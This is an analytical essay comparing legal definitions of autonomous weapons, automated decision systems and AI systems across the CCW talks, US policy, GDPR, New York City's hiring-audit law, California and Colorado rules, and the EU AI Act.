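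| Example | US directive | Red Cross | UN experts, 2026 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a target a person chose | Semi-autonomous | No | No | No |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, with an operator who can stop it | Yes, as a human-supervised type | Yes | Yes, if it can kill | No |
| Landmine | Excluded by name | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Drone sent to attack any tank it finds in an area | Probably yes | Yes | Yes, if it can kill | No, if people can recall it |
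| Software that proposes targets for a person to approve | No | No | No, unless it also operates as part of an autonomous weapon | No |

### How the UN wording changed

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the Group to formulate elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair then revised a single draft, the "rolling text", from session to session (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

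The 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted as autonomous when an operator had set the "parameters of the target(s)", so a government could not argue that a human had selected the targets merely because a commander had ordered a drone to attack only tanks. The American phrase "specific target groups" leaves more room for that argument. It covers three tanks that an operator picks at a bridge, but may not cover "any tank within ten kilometres".

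The Group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The agreed sentence replaces "functionally integrated" with "operating together", and adds that the weapon must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines the first change in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the station, but the two might still be "operating together". The chair told delegates that the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this.

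The difference is larger in a network where one sensor spots a vehicle, a program identifies it and the nearest drone attacks it. The parts may change with every strike, so nobody can list the weapon's components in advance. The definition depends on what the combination is capable of, so Sari thinks a sensor might count merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to review it as a weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that requires a legal check on new weapons. It isn't clear that the governments intended this.

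The ICRC was satisfied with the definition in the draft report but not with the rules attached to it. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC asked states not to narrow the definition and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposed wording covers weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", a phrase also used in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. It wanted to limit the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and a protected object later the same day, and an autonomous weapon might not detect the change.

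### Software that chooses targets

Software can influence whom a military attacks without being part of a weapon. A program might combine drone video with intercepted signals, rank possible targets and pass them to an officer. If the officer approves each strike, a human has selected the target, and none of the definitions above covers the program on its own.

That result is reasonable if the officer checks the evidence, but much less so if the officer has twenty seconds and is used to pressing "approve". The rolling text's call for states to reduce *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, covered only autonomous weapons. A program that sends recommendations to a person all day seems at least as likely to cause this bias.

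*Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, proposes extending the US definition to software that commands weapons. It argues that the American test has always been about selecting and engaging targets, so it should apply to the program that selects the target as well as the drone that carries the explosive. The proposal would cover software that acts without an operator, but not programs whose recommendations an officer approves, which are more common at present. In Ukraine, according to CSIS, a strike with one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

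The same paper shows how hard it can be to apply the word "autonomous" even to current weapons. It states that nobody has yet fielded a drone with complete autonomy and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but elsewhere it calls the V2U fully autonomous and reports that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems".

The American definition may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as central to the debate in Washington over whether the military has adequate safeguards for AI.

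### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Calo's point that autonomy is a spectrum also applies to weapons. A homing missile may steer itself for a few seconds, while a drone may circle for hours before it attacks. A person launches both, and both then act without help, so it can seem arbitrary to call only one of them autonomous.

One reply is that the law can regulate by specific task, such as whether a person has to watch the road or whether a person chose the target, without measuring a system's overall autonomy. These questions can usually be answered even when the overall degree of autonomy is unclear. They become difficult when a person is assigned the task but barely performs it, as when a driver looks at a phone or an officer has twenty seconds to review a target. A company or army can also add a token human to keep a system below the legal threshold.

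The US directive's wording has not settled these cases. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan proposes updating the definitions while keeping their basic structure.

Another reply accepts that autonomy comes in degrees and makes the duties vary with it. The December 2025 draft did this for weapons by asking states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make alone. A missile with a ten-second flight would satisfy most of those limits easily, and a drone that hunts for a day would not. This seems the better answer, because a mistake about the category matters less when the category doesn't decide everything. (The OECD's later definition of an AI system also refers to "varying levels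 of autonomy".)

The requirement of "appropriate" human judgment is vague. The American government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term, and that the judgment required could differ between weapons and between functions of the same weapon. That is probably true, but it leaves the armed forces to decide in each case how much judgment is enough.

### The November 2026 review conference

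The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. A majority of participating governments wanted binding rules. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war was enough.

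*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol", which would have meant a binding text. At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

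After twelve years of talks, governments had agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon, at least on paper, but were held up by disagreement over whether to negotiate a law about it. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it legally binding.

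## Automated decisions about people

Giving a person a token role can keep a weapon below a legal threshold, and it can do the same for software that scores job applicants, borrowers and tenants. For example, a program recommends that a bank refuse a loan, and an employee clicks to approve the recommendation. Since 2016, several laws and bills have tried to regulate such decisions by their effect on people, whatever kind of program is used. Nearly all of them have had trouble handling decisions in which an employee has only a token role.

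### The case for looking at effects

Suppose a landlord turns down a tenant because of a low score. The score may come from a neural network or from a spreadsheet formula that takes off ten points for each late payment. Either way, the tenant has the same reasons to want an explanation, to correct a payment wrongly recorded as late, and to have somebody reconsider the decision. A law limited to machine learning would protect her only if a neural network produced the score, and it would give landlords a reason to use formulas instead.

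A definition based on effects can also remain usable when AI techniques change. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, the OECD and others revised their definitions of AI to make sure they covered programs that generate text and images. Cavello and colleagues point out that definitions of an "automated decision system" needed no such update.

B Cavello argues that a definition like this should cover spreadsheets, because a spreadsheet is a consequential technology when someone uses it to make a consequential decision. The usual complaint is that covering spreadsheets makes the definition too broad, but the law can stay manageable by listing the decisions that matter, such as those about jobs, housing, credit and health care.

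It is harder to define how much a human must contribute before a decision stops being automated. If any involvement is enough, a company can avoid the law by paying someone to approve each decision without reviewing it. But the law would cover every program whose output an official looks at, even briefly, if no amount of involvement were enough.

### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly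 consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

The weak point is the word "solely". European data protection authorities advised that a token gesture did not count as human involvement and a reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision. This advice dealt with employees who approve every automated result, but it helped less when one company calculated the score and another made the decision.

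SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could not use these rights to get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank usually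 could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

After the judgment, the rules on automated decisions can apply even when a human makes the final decision, depending on how much that human relies on the score. The court did not specify how much reliance is enough. A bank that refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores probably draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 60 is harder to classify. An applicant would also struggle to find out how much a bank relies on the score.

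### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

In the United States, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to require companies to assess their automated decision systems. The bill followed reports that an algorithm built by Amazon had discriminated and that popular facial recognition programs often failed on black faces. It covered any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making, that impacts consumers".

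The word "facilitates" in the bill seems to cover tools that leave the final click to an employee, because it includes tools that merely help with a decision. But Ben Winters, who wrote the bill's entry in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, thinks companies could easily have avoided the bill by describing their processes as less automated than they were.

The 2022 version of the bill covered computation "the result of which serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". According to Cavello, the old phrase made software sound like a person, whereas the new one describes software as producing a result that somebody can use. The drafters also widened "computational process" to any "system, software, or process" to prevent disputes about what a process was. Critics thought this covered everything, so the drafters excluded "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data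 storage, which does not influence the decision.

Most of the narrowing came from other clauses. The bill applied only to companies above a certain size and only to a listed set of "critical decisions". But it covered the whole procedure in which a company used the software, as well as the software itself, because automation can speed up a process that was already harmful. For example, a benefits office could use a perfectly accurate program to apply an unfair rule to thousands of people a day.

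Cavello sees a possible gap in the bill, which did not define "decision". If a court took the word to mean a mental act, the bill might not cover software that simply acts.

Neither bill passed, and the sponsors reintroduced the 2022 version in June 2025. The White House used that version's definition in its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and senators used it in later bills.

### New York City's hiring law

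New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It applies to tools for hiring and promotion that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates.

The city council's test for human involvement was whether the employer used the tool to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then had to explain what that phrase meant. It proposed a rule in September 2022, revised it in December and held a second hearing in January, according to CIO Dive, before enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

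Under the final rule of April 2023, a tool substantially assisted or replaced human discretion only if the employer relied on its output alone, gave that output more weight than any other criterion, or used it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

These tests are much narrower than the council's wording. Most people would probably agree that a score counting for 40% of a hiring decision substantially assists it, but under the rule, whether the tool is covered depends on how the other 60% is divided. If an interview and a work sample count for 30% each, the tool is covered because the score outweighs each of them. If the interview counts for 40% and the work sample for 20%, the tool is not covered because the score only ties with the interview.

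The rule is more definite than "substantially", at least for an employer that writes its weights down. Many employers don't, and those that do can change them. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that two employers could use identical software and have different duties because they describe their hiring processes differently. Someone who applies to both might be protected by an audit at only one.

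Lobbying helped produce this result. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of the public comments on the rule, which found that industry had shaped the definition of a covered tool and influenced the choice to audit for race and sex but not for age, disability or pregnancy.

### The search for posted audits

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and look for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

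The study cannot show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have used it and decided that it was outside the definition, or sent their notices by email, or posted an audit where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a situation where outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption because only the employer knows how much weight it gives the score.

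Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a published audit that revealed a disparity could help someone bring a discrimination case worth far more.

The audits centre on the *impact ratio*, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible problem. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a terrible ratio and go on using the tool. (Illinois went further. Amendments to its Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to Cunningham and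 Witt (2026).)

In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them or withheld the results.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software scores people, so the gap overstates how many audits were missing. There was no central collection of audits, and employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

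Gerchick and colleagues also found that many applicants' sex or race was missing from the data, which can change the result. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, another 50 applicants might not have stated their sex. If all 50 were women and 10 of them advanced, the women's selection rate would be 50 out of 150, or 0.33, and their impact ratio would be 0.67, though the published audit would still show 0.8.

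### The comptroller's audit

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the main findings. The department depended on complaints, so the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline. The helpline misrouted 75% of these calls, which never reached the department.

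The department had also reviewed 32 bias audits that companies had posted and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

Those 17 problems reflect a failure of enforcement rather than the rule's narrow definition, because companies that had posted audits were already acting as if the law applied to them. The definition better explains why so few employers posted anything. It also weakens a system based on complaints, because applicants who receive no notice have no good way of knowing whether an employer used a covered tool and therefore have little basis for a complaint.

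### California's retreat to replacement

California's privacy law required the state's privacy agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology but did not define the term. The agency's November 2024 proposal covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, for example by producing a score that a reviewer used as a key factor. Industry groups objected that this definition could cover too many ordinary business decisions.

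The agency published a narrower text in May 2025 and finalised the rules that September. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

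An employee who approves every application without analysing it would fail that test, so the rule is stricter than the word "solely" suggests. A business can document a reviewer's training and authority fairly easily, but a regulator would find it much harder to prove that the reviewer analysed a particular application. A tool can also be the most important factor in every decision and remain outside the rules, as long as a qualified person considers its output each time.

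From 1 January 2027, businesses that use a covered tool for a significant decision must give notice beforehand and, with some exceptions, offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. The rules apply only to companies covered by California's privacy law, such as those with more than about $28 million in annual revenue (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's law, due to start on the same day, has no such size limit.

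### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broad AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It used the OECD's wording to define an AI system and focused on "high-risk" systems, which made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. An output could be a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. Under that test, having a human reviewer made little difference to whether a system was high-risk, because almost any score a reviewer reads could alter the outcome.

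The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about its complexity when he signed it, and the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company x.AI challenged it in federal court, and the state's attorney general agreed temporarily not to enforce it. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

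Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that Colorado now regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of high-risk AI. The new law drops the duties to manage risks and assess impacts. Companies must instead tell people when they use a covered tool, explain decisions that go against them and let them correct inaccurate data.

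The new law covers a tool that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The 2024 law required only that the output could alter the outcome. Applying the new test therefore requires working out what would have happened without the output, which is often impossible to know, even for the person who made the decision.

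The attorney general's draft rules of 6 October 2026 presume that a system's output influenced a decision if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision is consistent with it. A business can rebut this presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, such as a record that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects to the presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He argues that the draft confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software triggers the presumption simply because the software was right. He thinks this removes much of the incentive to have people review decisions.

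He is right that agreement proves very little, but the presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence, and only the business has any. New York's experience suggests that without the presumption, employers judge their own involvement and nobody outside can check. Consumer groups think the draft is still too weak. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, told the attorney general that many of the rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility.

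The Chamber also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply criteria set in advance by people, such as "if-then" cutoffs, because these tools exercise no discretion. Such tools are central to the argument for defining what the law covers by its effects, because a rule that rejects every tenant with a credit score below 620 determines who gets the flat without exercising any discretion. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* already contains a narrower exemption for spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. A formula that rejects people automatically would not qualify.

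Colorado also treats human review differently from California, where having a qualified reviewer exempts a tool from the rules. In Colorado, a person can request "meaningful human review" after an adverse decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Colorado's approach seems better, because hiring a reviewer does not remove everyone else's right to an explanation.

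In early December 2026, the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the attorney general's deadline for final rules. Enforcement may start later because the federal court's order protects companies from action over anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on x.AI's request for an injunction. The order also covers the replacement law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October.

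### One rejected applicant under each test

Suppose an employer's software gives a job applicant a low score. A trained recruiter with full authority reads the score, the CV and the interview notes, gives the interview the most weight, and rejects the applicant. The table applies each definition to the software. The answers follow from the wording and are not official rulings.

| Text | Test of human involvement | Is the software covered? |
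|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision based "solely" on automated processing | Probably not; the scoring may count if another company did it and the recruiter drew strongly on it |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2019 bill | Makes a decision or facilitates a human one | Yes |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2022 bill | Result serves as a basis for a decision | Yes, if the employer is large enough |
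| New York City, law of 2021 | Substantially assists or replaces discretion | Arguable |
| New York City, rule of 2023 | Sole factor, heaviest factor, or overrules other conclusions | No |
| California, proposal of 2024 | Replaces or substantially facilitates a human decision | Only if the score was a key factor |
| California, final rules of 2025 | Output used without human involvement | No |
| Colorado, law of 2024 | Assists the decision and could alter the outcome | Yes |
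| Colorado, law of 2026 | More than a trivial factor, and affects the outcome | Yes, if the score made a difference; the draft rules presume that it did |

### Risks outside the definition

Lawmakers who regulated decisions about people could see discrimination and unfair procedure more clearly than those who had regulated robots. These laws are meant to protect people like the loan applicant rejected by a biased program, who gets little help from the EU's product liability rules. Notice, explanation, correction and human review each address something that can go wrong when an institution judges an individual.

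Laws that cover only decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a home, do not cover dangers like a fake nude of a classmate made with an image generator, malicious code that a chatbot helps a criminal write, or a warehouse robot that crushes a worker's hand. Colorado's law explicitly exempts general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use.

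The definition can also fail to cover discrimination. Colorado's list of consequential decisions excludes advertising, but an employer that shows a job advert mainly to men influences who gets the job before anyone applies. Discriminatory targeting of housing adverts on Facebook was one of the cases that prompted the 2019 federal bill.

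## The broad definition of an "AI system"

A biased loan program, an image generator that makes fake nudes and a warehouse robot that crushes a worker's hand cause different kinds of harm, but engineers may have built all three with the same methods. A law about the technology could cover all three if its definition were broad enough, whereas a law about decisions would cover only the loan program. The OECD agreed on such a broad definition in 2019, and the EU spent the next five years writing its own for the AI Act.

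### The case for a single definition

The best reason to define the technology is that systems built this way tend to have similar faults. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attacks and a lack of transparency. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter that treats innocent words such as "will" or "visit" as signs of spam, though nobody can explain why. A lender's program can have the same fault, with worse results for the person it rejects. A legislature can deal with both by writing one set of rules on testing, records and documentation, and deciding separately which systems need them.

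Recital 12 of the AI Act gives three more reasons for a clear definition that follows international work: legal certainty, agreement between countries, and flexibility as the technology changes. Legal certainty matters, for example, to a company that sells one program to hospitals, banks and toy makers. If each industry had its own definition, the company would have to check three times whether its program was AI, and the answers might differ.

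A shared definition also helps trade. If each EU country wrote its own, a program could count as AI in France and ordinary software in Poland. The EU based the AI Act on its power to remove such differences between national laws. Outside the EU, the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and Colorado's first AI law both used the OECD's wording, so a company could reuse much of its legal analysis.

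A broad definition can also cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. A law that applied only to neural networks would need an amendment to cover a better technique that replaced them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) apply the phrase "machine-based" to quantum computers, and even to biological systems that can compute.

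### The American definition of 2018

The US Congress wrote its definition for the armed forces. Section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019, which became law in August 2018, provides that AI "includes" five things:

- systems that perform tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learn from experience;
- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, thought, communication or physical action;
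- systems designed to think or act like a human;
- sets of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
- systems designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals.

A system needs to match only one of the descriptions, and the word "includes" allows for systems that match none. In *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, from the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Mark Dalton, a former engineer at a US Navy research centre, explains that the Department of Defense needed a shared vocabulary to plan and buy AI, and a senior official to oversee it. A wide definition let that official look at old rule-based programs and new neural networks together. It also helped the department justify larger budgets and track AI spending.

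The same breadth would cause problems in a law that imposed duties. A household thermostat adjusts to unpredictable weather with little human oversight, so it arguably fits the first description. Dalton thinks the fourth could include basic statistical models, and he warns that the definition encourages "AI washing", or labelling ordinary software as AI to win money or prestige. The law also does not specify how much oversight is "significant". Later federal texts still used the definition as a template, which Dalton considers a mistake when those texts were meant to regulate.

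### The OECD's definition of 2019

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI in May 2019. It is not binding, but it contained the first definition of AI that so many governments had agreed on. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence "real or virtual environments", for objectives set by humans. It added that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy.

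The OECD chose to define an "AI system" because it found the term more concrete than "AI". This matters in practice because a regulator can order a company to repair or withdraw a system. Under the fourth American description, it might have to order the withdrawal of "a set of techniques", which it cannot do.

The OECD's *What is AI?* says that no clear line separates AI from other software. For example, many people no longer consider software that recognizes printed text to be AI, although it still uses textbook AI methods. The OECD therefore did not intend its definition to settle every case, and it expects legislators to add narrower criteria when they use the definition for a particular purpose.

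### From the expert group to Article 3(1)

The European drafting began with a group of experts appointed by the Commission in 2018. In April 2019 the group described AI systems as software, possibly with hardware, that perceives its surroundings, reasons about what it perceives and chooses the best action towards a complex goal. This fairly describes what many researchers try to build, but as a legal test it could leave out systems that work badly. Schuett identified the same problem in other definitions that require success.

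The Commission's proposal of April 2021 took the OECD's "human-defined objectives" and combined them with a list of techniques. Software was an AI system if its makers had used a technique from Annex I and it generated outputs that influenced its surroundings. (In the final act, "Annex I" is something else, a list of product safety laws.) The techniques fell into three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning;
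- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as *expert systems*, which apply rules and facts collected from specialists;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The list was meant to give companies certainty, and the Commission could have updated it without a new law. But it could do so only if people agreed on what its entries meant, and Trincado Castán points out that AI researchers have no commonly accepted classification of their techniques.

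In December 2022 the Council removed the annex. Its definition kept machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, dropped the statistical group, and required a system to have some autonomy and to infer how to achieve its objectives. The governments wanted to separate AI from simpler software. (They also wrote separate rules for general-purpose systems.)

Parliament removed the techniques altogether in June 2023 and returned to a definition close to the OECD's. The OECD then revised its own definition on 8 November 2023, a month before Parliament and the Council reached their deal on the AI Act. The final Article 3(1) follows the revised text almost word for word.

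The table paraphrases the main elements of each version.

| Text | What it is | Objectives | What it does | Outputs named | Autonomy and adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, April 2019 | Software, possibly with hardware, designed by humans | A complex goal | Perceives, reasons and chooses the best action | Actions | Can adapt its behaviour |
| OECD, May 2019 | Machine-based system | Human-defined | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Varying autonomy |
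| Commission, April 2021 | Software made with a technique in Annex I | Human-defined | Generates outputs | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | Neither |
| Council, December 2022 | System using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | A given set | Infers how to achieve the objectives | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | Elements of autonomy |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Machine-based system | Explicit or implicit | Generates outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Varying autonomy |
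| OECD, November 2023 | Machine-based system | Explicit or implicit | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Varying autonomy and adaptiveness |
| AI Act, 2024 | Machine-based system | Explicit or implicit | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Varying autonomy; may adapt after deployment |

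### What the changed words do

*Human-defined and implicit objectives.* The phrase "human-defined objectives" fits a chess program, whose makers program it to win, better than it fits a language model. A language model's makers train it to predict the next word of human writing, but it also picks up aims from the text that nobody specified. The OECD accepts that the engineer may not know what these are. Under the older wording, a company could have argued that its system pursued an objective no human had defined, and so was not an AI system. The words "explicit or implicit" remove that argument. They also cover objectives implied by rules. For example, a car programmed to stop at red lights serves the aim of avoiding accidents, even if that aim is not written in its code.

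Neither the 2019 OECD text nor Parliament's mentioned "content". The omission may have had no legal effect, because a chatbot's answer can be described as a long series of predictions. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* describes the addition of "content" in 2023 as a clarification that the text applies to generative systems.

The final definition depends mostly on the word "infers". In ordinary technical use, a model "infers" when it turns an input into an output, and a pocket calculator does something similar. The European Commission reads the longer phrase "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" as also referring to how the system is built. On this reading, developers must have used a technique that enables the system to derive how to generate its outputs. Recital 12 names two families of such techniques, machine learning and logic-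 and knowledge-based approaches, the same two that the Council kept in 2022. The list that Parliament had removed from the definition therefore returned in a recital, without the statistical group.

*Adaptiveness.* The OECD added adaptiveness because a system that keeps learning after its release can change in ways that invalidate its original safety tests, so a regulator would need assurances about every future version. A medical program, for example, might pass its tests in January, learn from patients and behave differently by June. The AI Act says only that a system "may" adapt, so the word does not change which systems the act covers. A program that never changes after its release can still meet the definition.

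The AI Act requires an AI system to have some *autonomy*, but this requirement is easy to meet. The European Commission considers a system autonomous enough if a person types in the inputs and the machine produces an output that the person has not specified exactly. Almost any useful program can do that, so the main test is whether the system "infers".

### Did the 2021 text cover almost all software?

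Many companies and legal scholars complained, with good reason, that the Commission's proposal covered nearly every computer program. A satnav uses a search method to find the shortest route, and a spreadsheet that draws a trend line through last year's sales uses a statistical approach. Both produce outputs for objectives that people have chosen, but hardly anyone would call either of them AI.

Those who wanted a narrower definition also argued that the legal rules suited learning systems better than older software. For example, a duty to examine training data would have no effect on a program that uses none. Engineers can usually explain an expert system's answer by tracing the rules that led to it, but they may have no usable explanation for a neural network's answer. MYCIN, a medical expert system from 1972, diagnosed infections using rules that doctors had supplied and could check.

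The reply to the last point is that a law can set different duties for different AI systems, so its definition doesn't have to separate them. Under Article 10 of the AI Act, for example, the quality rules for training data apply only to high-risk systems that learn from data, while other high-risk systems must meet the rules for their test data.

The more general reply is that the act's risk tiers limit which systems face duties. If a satnav's route planner counts as an AI system but the act attaches no duties to it, the label makes very little difference to the manufacturer. The European Commission argued in 2025 that the "vast majority" of AI systems would face no regulatory requirements under the act. This slightly understated the act's reach. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 had required the providers and deployers of all AI systems, whatever their risk, to ensure that their staff understood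 AI well enough, so even a company with a harmless system had to find out whether it was an AI system.

The reply is still mostly right, but it is also an argument against a narrower definition. If the tiers already remove harmless software, narrowing the definition mainly affects the dangerous uses. For example, a bank may assess borrowers, a use on the act's high-risk list, with a simple formula that deducts points for late payments. Because a person wrote the formula's rules, recital 12 excludes it from the definition, and none of the high-risk duties apply. Rejected customers have to rely on data protection or equality law instead.

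The Council's narrower definition probably spared many companies some paperwork but left out simple programs with serious uses. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how common such programs are in areas like lending and benefits, and on how well other laws deal with them. A broad definition combined with a short, accurate list of high-risk uses seems preferable. If the list is long or badly drafted, the case for a narrow definition gets stronger, because each mistake in the list affects more software under a broad one.

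### How intended purpose decides the tier

The AI Act bans a few practices, puts strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, and requires disclosures for some others, for example telling people that they are talking to a machine. Which rules apply to a system depends mostly on its *intended purpose*, the use the provider intends for it, as shown by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents.

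The act regulates software that analyses faces according to its use, even though the underlying techniques could be almost identical. It imposes no special duties for a camera that takes the picture when everybody is smiling. Software that a shop buys to read its customers' emotions is high-risk. Software that an employer uses to detect which staff are bored is banned, because the act permits emotion recognition at work only for medical or safety reasons.

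A system's intended purpose is different from the "objectives" in the definition. In a European Commission example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with particular tasks. The objective helps establish whether the assistant is an AI system, and the intended purpose determines which rules apply to it.

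The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when Annex III lists its use, such as hiring, education, credit or policing. A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. The second is when the system is a product such as a lift, toy or medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an independent body to assess the product.

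The advantage of this approach over testing the technology is that a provider knows what it is selling a system for. The drawback is that the provider also writes the description of that purpose. A firm may sell a program for ranking documents, and an employer may then use it to rank job applicants, a high-risk use the firm never intended.

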